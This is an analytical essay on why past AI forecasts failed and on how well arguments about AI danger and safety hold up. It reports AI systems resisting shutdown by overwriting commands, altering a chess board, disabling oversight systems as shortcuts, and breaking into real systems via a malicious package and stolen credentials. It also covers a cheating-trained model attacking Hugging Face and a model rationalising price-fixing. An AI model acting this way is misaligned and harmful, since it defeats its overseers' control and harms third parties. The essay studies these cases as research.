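Mitchell applies McDermott's point about misleading names to benchmarks. By 2021 programs had beaten the measured human score on a test called General Language Understanding Evaluation, and the press reported that computers understood language better than people. The test covered only a small part of what its name suggests, and programs could often use statistical shortcuts to get the answers.

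Unflattering names can mislead too. Critics called early language models "stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete on steroids", which made it easy to assume that the models would never do more than mimic text. Being misled by names is probably the least important error in this group, since no forecast in the record clearly failed because of one, though a good name must have made some forecasts easier to believe.

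### How Mitchell's list has aged

Mitchell wrote in 2021 that conversational companions had proved much harder to build than many people expected, that the skills needed for charades were "far beyond" AI, and that nobody knew how to give machines common sense. Chatbots now converse fluently on almost any subject and can state many everyday facts that nobody wrote down for them. A lack of language or common sense is therefore no longer a good reason to call charades impossible for AI, although acting out the clues would still require a capable robot.

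In a later essay, *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, Mitchell accepts that AI can converse and win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Her criticism of tests has held up better. She describes a network that seemed good at identifying skin cancer but relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant growths. She also cites tests by Apple researchers, reported in 2025, in which an irrelevant detail was enough to confuse the models. One problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked and mentioned that five were smaller than average. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but changing a question slightly and asking it again is still a useful test.

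Mitchell's argument about bodies has weakened most. She argued that human intelligence depends on emotions, a sense of self and a body, and that these may not be separable. Since then, AI systems that have none of these, as far as anyone can tell, have done a great deal of intellectual work. She now grants that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical world, but thinks the models' strange mistakes show that they represent it differently from people. That may be true, but it is a much weaker reason to expect slow progress than her original argument.

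### Errors that made AI seem too far

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, and Minsky and Papert each found a real limit of the methods of their time but treated it as applying to machines in general, or to a much wider class of them than it did. LeCun did the same with the object on the table. Dreyfus was still making this error in 2012, the year deep learning won the ImageNet contest, when he wrote that there was "no reason to think that we are making progress towards AI". His account of the first-step fallacy doesn't support that conclusion, because a method can still reach its goal even if its early success is poor evidence that it will.

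A forecaster can avoid this error and still assume that no new method will arrive in time. That assumption is often reasonable over a short period, but it becomes riskier over a longer one. Nobody knows a field's true yearly chance of finding a method that solves its problem, but suppose it is 3%. The chance of finding at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, so someone who bets against it will usually win. Over a hundred years, the chance is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Levy's original ten-year bet on chess was therefore much safer than Hut's suggestion that Go might take a century.

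The third error is extending a straight line when progress follows a curve. Todd made this error when he read benchmark scores in percentage points, although scores tend to follow an S-curve. Participants in the 2022 tournament may have done the same, but the published results don't show how they reached their numbers.

People who expect exponential growth make the opposite mistake, so choosing a steeper curve is not a safe correction. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year" and that within a decade the rise would exceed a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual rise at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Even the right curve can lead to a wrong conclusion. The futurist Patrick Dixon was roughly right about how fast the cost of telephone lines would fall, but wrongly concluded that households would install many of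 them.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing such trends by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and considering whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law, the steady growth in transistors on a chip, does fairly well because engineers kept it going through several changes of technology. Kurzweil's broader law, which covers both evolution and technology, does badly because a meteor or a second Black Death could have shifted its dates.

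### Errors in both directions

Forecasters on both sides gave ranges that were too narrow, or no range at all. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini urged people to write down their predictions. He had noticed that many people held very confident opinions about AI, and he thought they would have been equally confident five years earlier. In his survey, people's 90% ranges were so narrow and so far apart that most had to miss the correct answer.

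This kind of overconfidence is visible before anyone knows the answer. Suppose ten people each give a range that they are 90% sure contains next year's top score on some test. If the ten were well calibrated, about one of them would be wrong on average. But if no possible score falls inside more than four of the ranges, at least six people will be wrong whatever the score is.

AI researchers have sometimes done much better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds only one result outside the 90% ranges of the 352 experts whom Grace surveyed in 2016. They had expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds by the time of the article. The article's assessment of the experts is less favorable after it considers a second survey. A range can also be too wide to plan around. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work in partnership for about 15 years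 before machines could do much thinking alone, but he admirably acknowledged his uncertainty by adding that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Forecasters often have something to gain from being believed. The Georgetown demonstration brought in research money, and Tesla's chief executive was predicting the future of software that the company was selling. Critics can also win attention with a confident "never". But motives are hard to establish. In 1961, Shannon said that translation might need a new type of computer, yet that same year he "confidently" expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. He may have been speaking to different audiences, or seen no conflict between the two statements. An incentive also doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. According to Todd, company leaders came closer to the truth about 2025 and 2026 than superforecasters did, although the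 leaders had far more to gain.

A forecaster's reputation can also make listeners less critical, which may be why nobody on stage questioned Hinton. Armstrong and colleagues recommend imagining that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, had made the same prediction, and checking whether it still seems convincing.

After a miss, many forecasters redefined what they had claimed. Hinton said he had meant only image analysis, and Marcus broadened his definition of a hybrid. According to Luu, some futurists protect their reputations by making vague predictions and claiming anything similar as a success, while others make hundreds of predictions and count only the hits. These habits can't have caused the original mistake, but they keep forecasters from learning from it, which makes another more likely.

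### Shanteau's conditions for good judgement

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed the conditions under which experts tend to judge well or badly. The nature of the task matters most, even more than the expert's own qualities. Armstrong and colleagues apply his list to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive and find almost every condition unfavourable. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, which they don't discuss, meet more of the conditions for good judgment.

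| Experts judge better when | Date of human-level AI | Next year's benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| They get prompt feedback | None for decades | Within a year |
| The task repeats | It happens once | New results every few months |
| What they judge stays the same | Methods keep changing | Methods change, but less in a year |
| They agree on what they are judging | They dispute what would count | The test is fixed |
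| They can divide the problem into parts | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong and colleagues consider feedback especially important. A weather forecaster learns the result the next day and soon has hundreds of results to study. Simon had to wait ten years to check his chess forecast, and he made bolder forecasts in the meantime.

Feedback may help explain why the 2025 survey was so accurate about benchmarks. But its participants had no long record of making such forecasts, and the LEAP panel's forecasts were too low even over similarly short periods.

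### The cases and the errors

| Error | Clear cases | Who avoided it | Question for a new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-step fallacy | Georgetown–IBM, Cyc | Yngve on translation | What does the full problem contain that the simple version left out? |
| Judging difficulty by what people find hard | Dartmouth proposal | Good on the lizard | Has anyone measured how hard this is for a machine? |
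| Taking one task for the whole job | Hinton on radiologists, chess as the key to intelligence | The Mayo Clinic | How much of the work did the test cover, and who chose the examples? |
| Names that assume the result | General Problem Solver, language benchmarks | Newell and Simon's name for the field | Would the claim convince anyone if the program were called G0034? |
| Taking a method's limit for a machine's | Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, LeCun | Yngve, ALPAC | Would the obstacle remain if someone used a different method? |
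| Assuming no new method | Hut on Go, Levy in 1973 | Hsu on Go | How often has the field changed methods over a period this long? |
| Straight line on a curve | Todd's early forecasts | The 2025 survey on FrontierMath | What shape has progress taken so far, and does the measure have a ceiling? |
| Narrow ranges | Good in 1959 and 1970, Carlini's survey | Researchers surveyed in 2016 | How often have results fallen outside this forecaster's ranges? |
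| Incentives | Driverless-car executives | Levy, who staked his own money | What does the forecaster gain now, and lose if wrong? |
| Redefining the claim | Kurzweil, Marcus | Schank in 1984 | What result did the forecaster agree in advance to count as a miss? |
| Little feedback | All dates for human-level AI | One-year benchmark forecasts | How many similar forecasts has this person already had graded? |

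Some of these entries are debatable. Hsu, for example, allowed for change but was wrong about which method would work.

### Do the errors explain the failures?

An error explains a failure only if forecasts that contain it fail more often than forecasts that don't. The cases alone can't show this, because most were chosen for having failed. Nobody has counted the real proportions, but suppose that 80% of failed forecasts and 60% of accurate ones extrapolated from an early success. If a new forecast seemed equally likely to succeed or fail, finding this reasoning in it would raise its estimated chance of failure from 50% to only about 57%.

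The same reasoning also appears in good forecasts. Levy won his bet partly because computer chess lacked new ideas, but he was wrong when he relied on this to predict further ahead in 1973. People who expected larger language models to keep improving extrapolated from early successes, as Dostert had, but they were right.

Avoiding one of these errors can also lead a forecaster into the opposite one. Someone looking at GPT-3 in 2020 could have avoided the first-step fallacy by predicting little further progress, and so underestimated what a new method would do. With hindsight, anyone can pick the error that fits the result. Armstrong and colleagues admit that their tools give only weak evidence in advance, since those tools would have favoured the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus.

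A few of these errors have better support than the others. When forecasters give narrow ranges that don't overlap, at most one can be right. Shanteau's work on feedback draws on many professions besides AI forecasting. The radiology case offers a rough comparison, because Hinton and the Mayo Clinic considered the same technology in the same year, and the clinic, which knew what its radiologists' work involved, made the better forecast. Moravec's paradox and the first-step fallacy are mainly reasons for a forecaster to be less certain, and don't show whether the predicted date should be earlier or later.

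### Habits of better forecasters

Luu compared well-known futurists with a few people whose forecasts had turned out well. The futurists he could score were right at most 10% of the time. They tended to apply one big idea to every subject, express great certainty, and know little about the details. The better forecasters understood their subject deeply and examined their own misses. Luu scored the programmer Steve Yegge at about 50%, and Yegge thought people had been too generous to him.

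Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, which weakens this comparison. Knowledge of the subject was not enough, either. Luu credits Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s with remarkable foresight about the internet, but a later chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had equally good information and said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain significant market share. The economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect score in Luu's review, largely because he made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. This approach is good for avoiding mistakes, but forecasters using it would rarely have anticipated a breakthrough.

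Simple models often predict better than the experts who build them, as Kurzweil's did. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that an expert divide a problem into parts, write down a rule for combining them, and use the rule's answer instead of a general impression. One bad number can spoil that answer, as Cotra's model shows, but her critics could find the number and replace it, which nobody could do with Simon's ten-year prediction.

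Some AI forecasters now write down their predictions and grade them in public, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with "AI 2027". The AI Futures Project says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that it found this useful for 2025, and it invites others to join it for another year.

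## Do arguments that AI is dangerous repeat these errors?

People who warn about AI have also made forecasts with specific dates, and some of these failed as badly as Simon's. But their main arguments are about what advanced AI would do, and those could be right even if the dates were wrong.

### Dated forecasts by people who warn about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop and spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. He started out trying to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. In a 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he explained why he now expected its arrival, which he called the Singularity, around 2008 instead of 2025 or 2035. His main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing" himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by a factor of 1,000 to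 10,000, because he reasoned that the brain needs vast numbers of neurons just to make up for their slow speed of about 200 steps a second.

That October, in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, he described his forecast as a curve that peaked at 2008–2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. In *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), he extended the most likely period to 2015 but kept the same outer limits. No superhuman AI had arrived by 2020, so his range was much too narrow. He deserves credit for giving a range, but his confidence rested on a design that nobody had built or tested.

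Some of Yudkowsky's other dates were targets. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) aimed to reach the Singularity by 2010, preferably 2005, and he wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it. In *Re: Singularity?* (1999), he had estimated that other researchers could reach it without him by 2020.

Around the same time, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, "no later than 2010". He thought people would almost certainly misuse it and that only superintelligence could prevent disaster. He was about 20, and he later disowned everything he wrote before 2003.

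OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 is a less clear case. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear looks exaggerated now, but OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. The precaution delayed the full release by nine months and implied only that serious misuse was possible.

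Yudkowsky did better in a disagreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects a more gradual transition to advanced AI. In 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, according to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's system had done it. Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's, at 16%, is 0.71. Lower scores are better, so both forecasts were poor, but Yudkowsky's was slightly better.

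Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he would raise his estimate of the chance that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and that would be settled "before the end of days", but had found nothing suitable. Two people can therefore disagree enormously about the danger of AI and still expect much the same events over the next few years, so their forecasting records are a poor way to choose between them.

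The best early forecast by someone worried about AI is probably "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before his work on "AI 2027". Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the story's technical claims mostly held up. Kokotajlo predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. His estimate of the size of the largest training run of 2024 was also close.

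His political and cultural predictions were much less accurate. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems. Nardo argues that anyone willing to take exponential trends seriously could forecast the technology, but no such trend exists for politics. This matters for predictions of catastrophe because they also depend on how companies, voters and governments respond when they see the danger coming.

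### Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and could hope only to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

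Garfinkel acknowledged choosing his examples to show one side of the record. He thought the old nanotechnology forecast was especially relevant because, like the new one, it predicted that an emerging technology would very probably kill everyone soon. He also criticised Yudkowsky's early-2010s estimate of a roughly 50% chance of doom. The arguments published at that time relied on AI improving extremely suddenly, which many researchers later found less convincing.

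The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that many people have cleaner records only because they never made a large claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for it and still take Yudkowsky's general outlook seriously. Ngo thought that even halving Yudkowsky's probabilities would rarely change decisions about which alignment projects to fund.

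Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed. To someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case out of 10,000, so nearly all the money for preventing pandemics should go elsewhere. For someone who puts the risk below 50%, the same reasoning reduces the value of preventing pandemics by less than half.

Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, and that he should have explained how he chose his examples. He still thought the examples showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. I. J. Good's predicted dates show that someone can have an important idea and still be bad at forecasting when it will be realized. Yudkowsky's arguments are original enough to be worth studying, but that is a weak reason to adopt his probabilities.

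### Instrumental convergence

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would develop certain "drives". His example was a superintelligent chess computer that cares only about chess. It would still try to protect itself, improve itself and acquire more resources, because all of these would help it win. Other writers call this idea instrumental convergence. The argument has four steps:

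1. An advanced AI will be good at choosing actions that serve its goal.
2. Surviving, gaining resources and keeping the goal unchanged are useful for almost any goal.
3. The AI will therefore tend to do these things even if nobody programmed it to.
4. It will do them even when they harm people, unless its goal gives it a reason not to.

A simple calculation shows why the second step is plausible. Suppose an AI can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If it ranks the ten outcomes at random, its favourite will require staying on 90% of the time. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a more general proof that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most goals involves gaining power. But developers don't choose goals at random, and no real system follows the best possible strategy.

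Armstrong and colleagues divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim and a strong one. They considered it nearly certain that an AI of ordinary design *could* develop these drives, which is the weak claim. The strong claim, that such an AI very probably *would*, depends on several assumptions that Omohundro did not defend.

People are an obvious counterexample, since many turn down power and money and few work hard at becoming more rational. A defender therefore has to explain why AI would differ. Omohundro also expected an AI to turn itself into a perfectly consistent maximiser of some measurable quantity, because an inconsistent agent can be exploited. Armstrong and colleagues replied that people are inconsistent yet rarely get exploited repeatedly. An AI might even avoid such a change because it could lose something it values. An AI that seeks more resources is dangerous only if it would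 hurt people to get them, which is more likely if its goals are simple than if they resemble human morality.

The strong claim may therefore repeat Bar-Hillel's mistake of overgeneralising. Bar-Hillel assumed that a limit of one kind of program applied to all machines, and Omohundro assumed that nearly all machines would behave like one idealised agent. Armstrong and colleagues still valued the idealised agent as a simple model, like supply and demand curves in economics, because designers can ask how their own system differs from it.

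Early tests seemed to support the strong claim. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with attempts to teach apes language, describes a test in which models solved maths problems until they were told to let themselves be shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly ordered not to. In another test, models that were losing to a strong chess program sometimes altered the board. But *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that a follow-up analysis could explain much of the resistance to shutdown by unclear instructions and small details of the prompt.

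The researchers built a more careful test in which ten models worked on seven ordinary office and computing tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to save the results of a training run before a cost-control system stopped the run. It could either export the results with an approved tool or disable the system. The researchers changed one condition at a time, such as whether anyone was watching and whether the approved method worked.

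The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those. When the approved method was blocked, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical made no comparable difference. These results fit a modest version of the theory, in which models sometimes break rules when they can't finish a task otherwise, but they don't appear to show a general tendency to seek power.

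The strong claim also suggests that training a model harder to reach goals should make such behaviour more common. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using 16 successive versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B. They gave each version 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown or hiding bad behaviour, and another AI judged the answers.

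| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, after imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate of power-seeking rose and then fell below its starting level, which is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking. It is weak evidence about advanced AI, because the model was small and only wrote about these actions rather than taking them. When the rate peaked, a second AI judge agreed with the first on 55% of the answers.

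The most serious evidence comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to get an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When this failed, it found a free email service and published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

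Anthropic found no attempt to hide these actions and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. That is reassuring in some ways, but it is not evidence against instrumental convergence, because Omohundro's chess computer has no goal beyond chess either. Mythos 5 looked for money and broke into other people's systems as a means to a trivial end, and the weak claim is that an AI could do this.

The incidents give less support to the strong claim. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. In later tests, it stopped when the evidence that they were real became unambiguous, but weaker evidence hardly changed its behaviour. Another model stopped by itself when it recognised a real target, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran that moment. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models.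 A drive that depends so much on the model and its training is not close to inevitable.

*Institutional AI* notes that no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking exists and suggests that current systems are probably not sophisticated enough for it. This explanation is reasonable and may be true, but if defenders of the strong claim explain every negative result this way, no test can count against the claim. They should say which abilities a system would need before they would expect it to seek power, and count the prediction as failed if a system with those abilities does not.

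### Rapid self-improvement

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few lines long. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The reasoning is sound but leaves out how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the missing quantity as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

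Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and every improvement doubles the speed of research. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last.

| Research needed, compared with the previous improvement | Months for the first four improvements |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In the first row, the times shrink so fast that any number of improvements would fit into four years, until some physical limit stopped this. In the last row, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Good's argument is the same in all three rows, so we can't use it to determine which one describes the world.

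In late 2008, Yudkowsky gave a very specific answer in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would improve itself suddenly. Hanson thought it would not. Garfinkel quotes Yudkowsky's picture of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little computing power would have a few deep insights and write an AI that could reprogram itself. Hanson asked about the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky thought that sounded too fast except at the very end, and suggested some years of work up to a critical point, followed by several enormous jumps.

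Nothing like this has happened. The companies closest to automating AI research employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars on computing. Hanson had argued that computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more than Yudkowsky thought, and that view fits the record better. But Hanson did not foresee deep learning, since the project he praised was Cyc.

AI does now speed up AI research, as Good's argument requires. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that it was making one company's progress 1.7 times as fast, though the estimate relies on a guess by METR. Expecting much larger speedups to follow could repeat the first-step fallacy. If research goes 1.7 times as fast, a project that used to take 100 days takes 59, so AI has removed 41 days. To make research ten times as fast, it would have to remove 90. The remaining days may involve different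 work, such as waiting for large experiments to finish or deciding which questions are worth asking. If AI could never shorten 20 of the 100 days, research could not go more than five times as fast.

The best reply is that AI has repeatedly taken over work that people expected it to take over last. An intelligence explosion also doesn't need to start in a small project or finish within a week to be dangerous, because several years of progress in one year could be too fast for companies' safety testing and almost any legislature. The evidence of 2026 makes a large speed-up considerably more likely than it seemed in 2020, but nobody has measured whether the next improvements will be easier or harder to find.

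### Goals that training did not intend

Nobody writes a goal into a modern AI system. Developers reward good behaviour and hope that the network learns the goal they had in mind. The counting argument gives a reason to doubt this. In a 2023 report on scheming AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a version of it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Training selects a network for how it behaves, not for why.
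2. Many different goals would lead to good behaviour in training. An AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well so that its developers would not change it.
3. Only a few of these goals are ones the developers intended.
4. Training will therefore probably produce an unintended goal.

Carlsmith considered this inconclusive and put the chance of such scheming at about 25%, assuming developers train advanced AI with ordinary methods.

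Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Suppose there are 20 possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a network trains on ten of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one is completely right. If every way were equally likely, the network would get about half of the new inputs wrong. Real networks usually do far better because training strongly favours some solutions over others, so counting the possibilities is no use without knowing which ones training favours.

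This objection defeats the simple version of the argument. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the right method is to count network weight settings that produce each kind of behaviour rather than abstract possibilities, because simple solutions correspond to many more settings. That explains why networks generalise, and it leaves open the possibility that an unintended goal is simpler than the intended one. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on how simple different goals are inside a network, which nobody knows how to measure.

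The word "goal" may also make the argument more persuasive. McDermott's test for programs can be used here, by renaming the thing inside the network G0034 and seeing whether the argument still convinces anyone. A person's goal usually stays the same from one situation to the next, but a network may instead have learned a collection of habits that looks like a goal only in some situations.

Experiments are a better guide than counting. *Institutional AI* cites a review that found strong evidence of AI systems exploiting badly written objectives, and growing evidence of systems learning the wrong goal even when the objective is correct. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. It then tested the model on a simulation of a real incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The cheating version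 carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary Claude models did.

So bad behaviour learned in one setting can spread to a much more serious one, as the warnings imply. But the behaviour resembled what training had rewarded, rather than appearing at random from a vast space of possible goals, and better training reduced it. Anthropic scored models from 1 to 10 on how far they twisted evidence to justify their actions. Extra training on when to stop lowered the average for one version of Mythos 5 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

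The developers' understanding is less reassuring than those numbers. Anthropic never found a single cause for the twisted reasoning, and its pre-release tests did not reveal how severe the problem was. It left some of the relevant training out of Mythos 5, partly because employees found the resulting model more usable, and now calls that a mistake. Some of this surprised even specialists. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

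### Human values that are hard to specify

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, so the building explodes and throws her body out. To wish safely, the person would have to specify that she should be alive, uninjured and so on without end. Many early warnings used examples like this to show that nobody could write down everything people care about.

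Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that language models had weakened this argument. GPT-4 could read a description of the burning building and explain why the wish had gone wrong, and it answered ordinary moral questions about as sensibly as a typical person. Developers therefore had something close to the function that had seemed so hard to write, and could use it to judge another AI's plans. Barnett thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues should admit that this part of the problem had been easier than they expected.

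On this reading, the early warnings resemble Bar-Hillel's argument about the toy box. He assumed that someone would have to write down the everyday facts a machine needed, but language models learned them from text, along with a great deal about human values.

Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people and worried instead that it would understand and not care. Older texts support them, so this does not appear to be another case of forecasters redefining a claim after a miss. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might know what its programmers had meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had made the same point a year earlier in the essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care".

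Barnett had anticipated this reply. He claimed that they had treated getting human values into a usable form as a hard problem in its own right, which came before making an AI follow those values, not that they had expected AI to be ignorant. He was largely right, since otherwise the long lists of things a wish leaves out would have had little purpose. Current models are good at judging what people value in familiar situations. It is unknown whether their judgement would hold up against a much more capable AI looking for loopholes.

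A model can understand the right value and still not act on it. In a 2026 example, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and later found excuses for doing it in a simulated business. Barnett's argument therefore removes one of the old reasons for thinking AI is dangerous, but the argument about learned goals still supports that conclusion.

### How much certainty the four arguments support

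Each argument has a modest form that the evidence supports and a strong form that nobody has shown to be true.

| Argument | Well supported | Not established | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | AI sometimes seeks resources or breaks rules to finish a task | Almost any advanced AI would do so whatever the harm | Taking an idealised agent for all machines |
| Rapid self-improvement | AI speeds up AI research | The speed-up will feed on itself until people are left far behind | First-step fallacy |
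| Learned goals | Training can produce serious behaviour that nobody intended | Unintended goals are almost inevitable | Treating all possibilities as equally likely |
| Hard-to-specify values | An AI can know what people value and act against it | People can't put their values into a form a machine can use | Taking a method's limit for a machine's |

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on the strong forms in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth, but they don't say when. They also argue that some things are easy to predict even when the details are not, just as anyone can tell that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

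Leaving out the date was a sensible lesson to draw from Yudkowsky's record, but it means nobody can check the forecast until someone builds a superintelligence. The comparison with ice is weak because people have watched ice melt many times and have never seen a superintelligence. The book relies heavily on evolution instead. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet they invented contraception. This is a good example of training with an unintended result, but it is a single case, and nobody could inspect evolution's products or correct them halfway through.

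The book's claim also requires that no method of alignment or control will be good enough in time. Dreyfus and Hut made a similar assumption about AI's abilities, and research proved them wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that researchers who failed at Go could try again the next year, while a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. This is a strong reason to want better evidence before building one, but it doesn't show that the attempt would fail. Lack of practice makes forecasters unreliable here as well as engineers.

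The four arguments justify serious concern and a wide range of estimates, but not the near-certainty in the book's title. Much lower estimates can still be alarming. Garfinkel wrote in 2022 to warn against exaggerated estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, and he called even that "extremely high".

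## Do arguments that AI will stay safe repeat these errors?

People who expect AI to stay under human control have made fewer failed predictions about dates than Yudkowsky, because they seldom give dates. But some of their claims about the future rest on the same kind of reasoning as the old forecasts about chess and translation.

### False alarms as a reference class

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts about one wave a year since 2023 in which fears about AI safety have taken over public discussion. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments". The latest wave came in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who thought AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. But the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026),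 in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote that AI companies have no idea how to create superintelligence, and called self-improving AI a "trope" that futurists have peddled since the 1960s.

Such replies rest on a reasonable outside view. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to bring disaster by about 2010, and OpenAI worried about GPT-2. Each warning came with plausible reasons, and none of these disasters happened on the predicted scale. Someone who hears another plausible warning should remember how the earlier ones turned out.

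We can put a rough number on this with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If we start with no idea how often alarms are true, and *n* in a row prove false, the chance that the next one is true is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

After twenty false alarms, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, that the next one is real. A sceptic could fairly start from a lower figure than the rule does. But 4.5% is close to the risk of existential catastrophe that Garfinkel called "extremely high", so a run of false alarms does not by itself make a new one safe to ignore.

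Some of the alarms also don't belong on the list. The 2023 letter called for a pause but gave no date for a disaster, so no predicted date has passed. Other warnings look false because people acted on them. Programmers spent years repairing software before 1 January 2000, and the small number of failures that day doesn't show the repairs were unnecessary.

The larger difficulty is choosing the reference class. Armstrong and colleagues note that people who take an outside view rarely justify grouping their examples together, except by saying that they look similar. Several groupings are possible here, and they support different conclusions.

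| Reference class | Past cases | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of superhuman AI | Every deadline so far has passed without it | Doubt any particular date |
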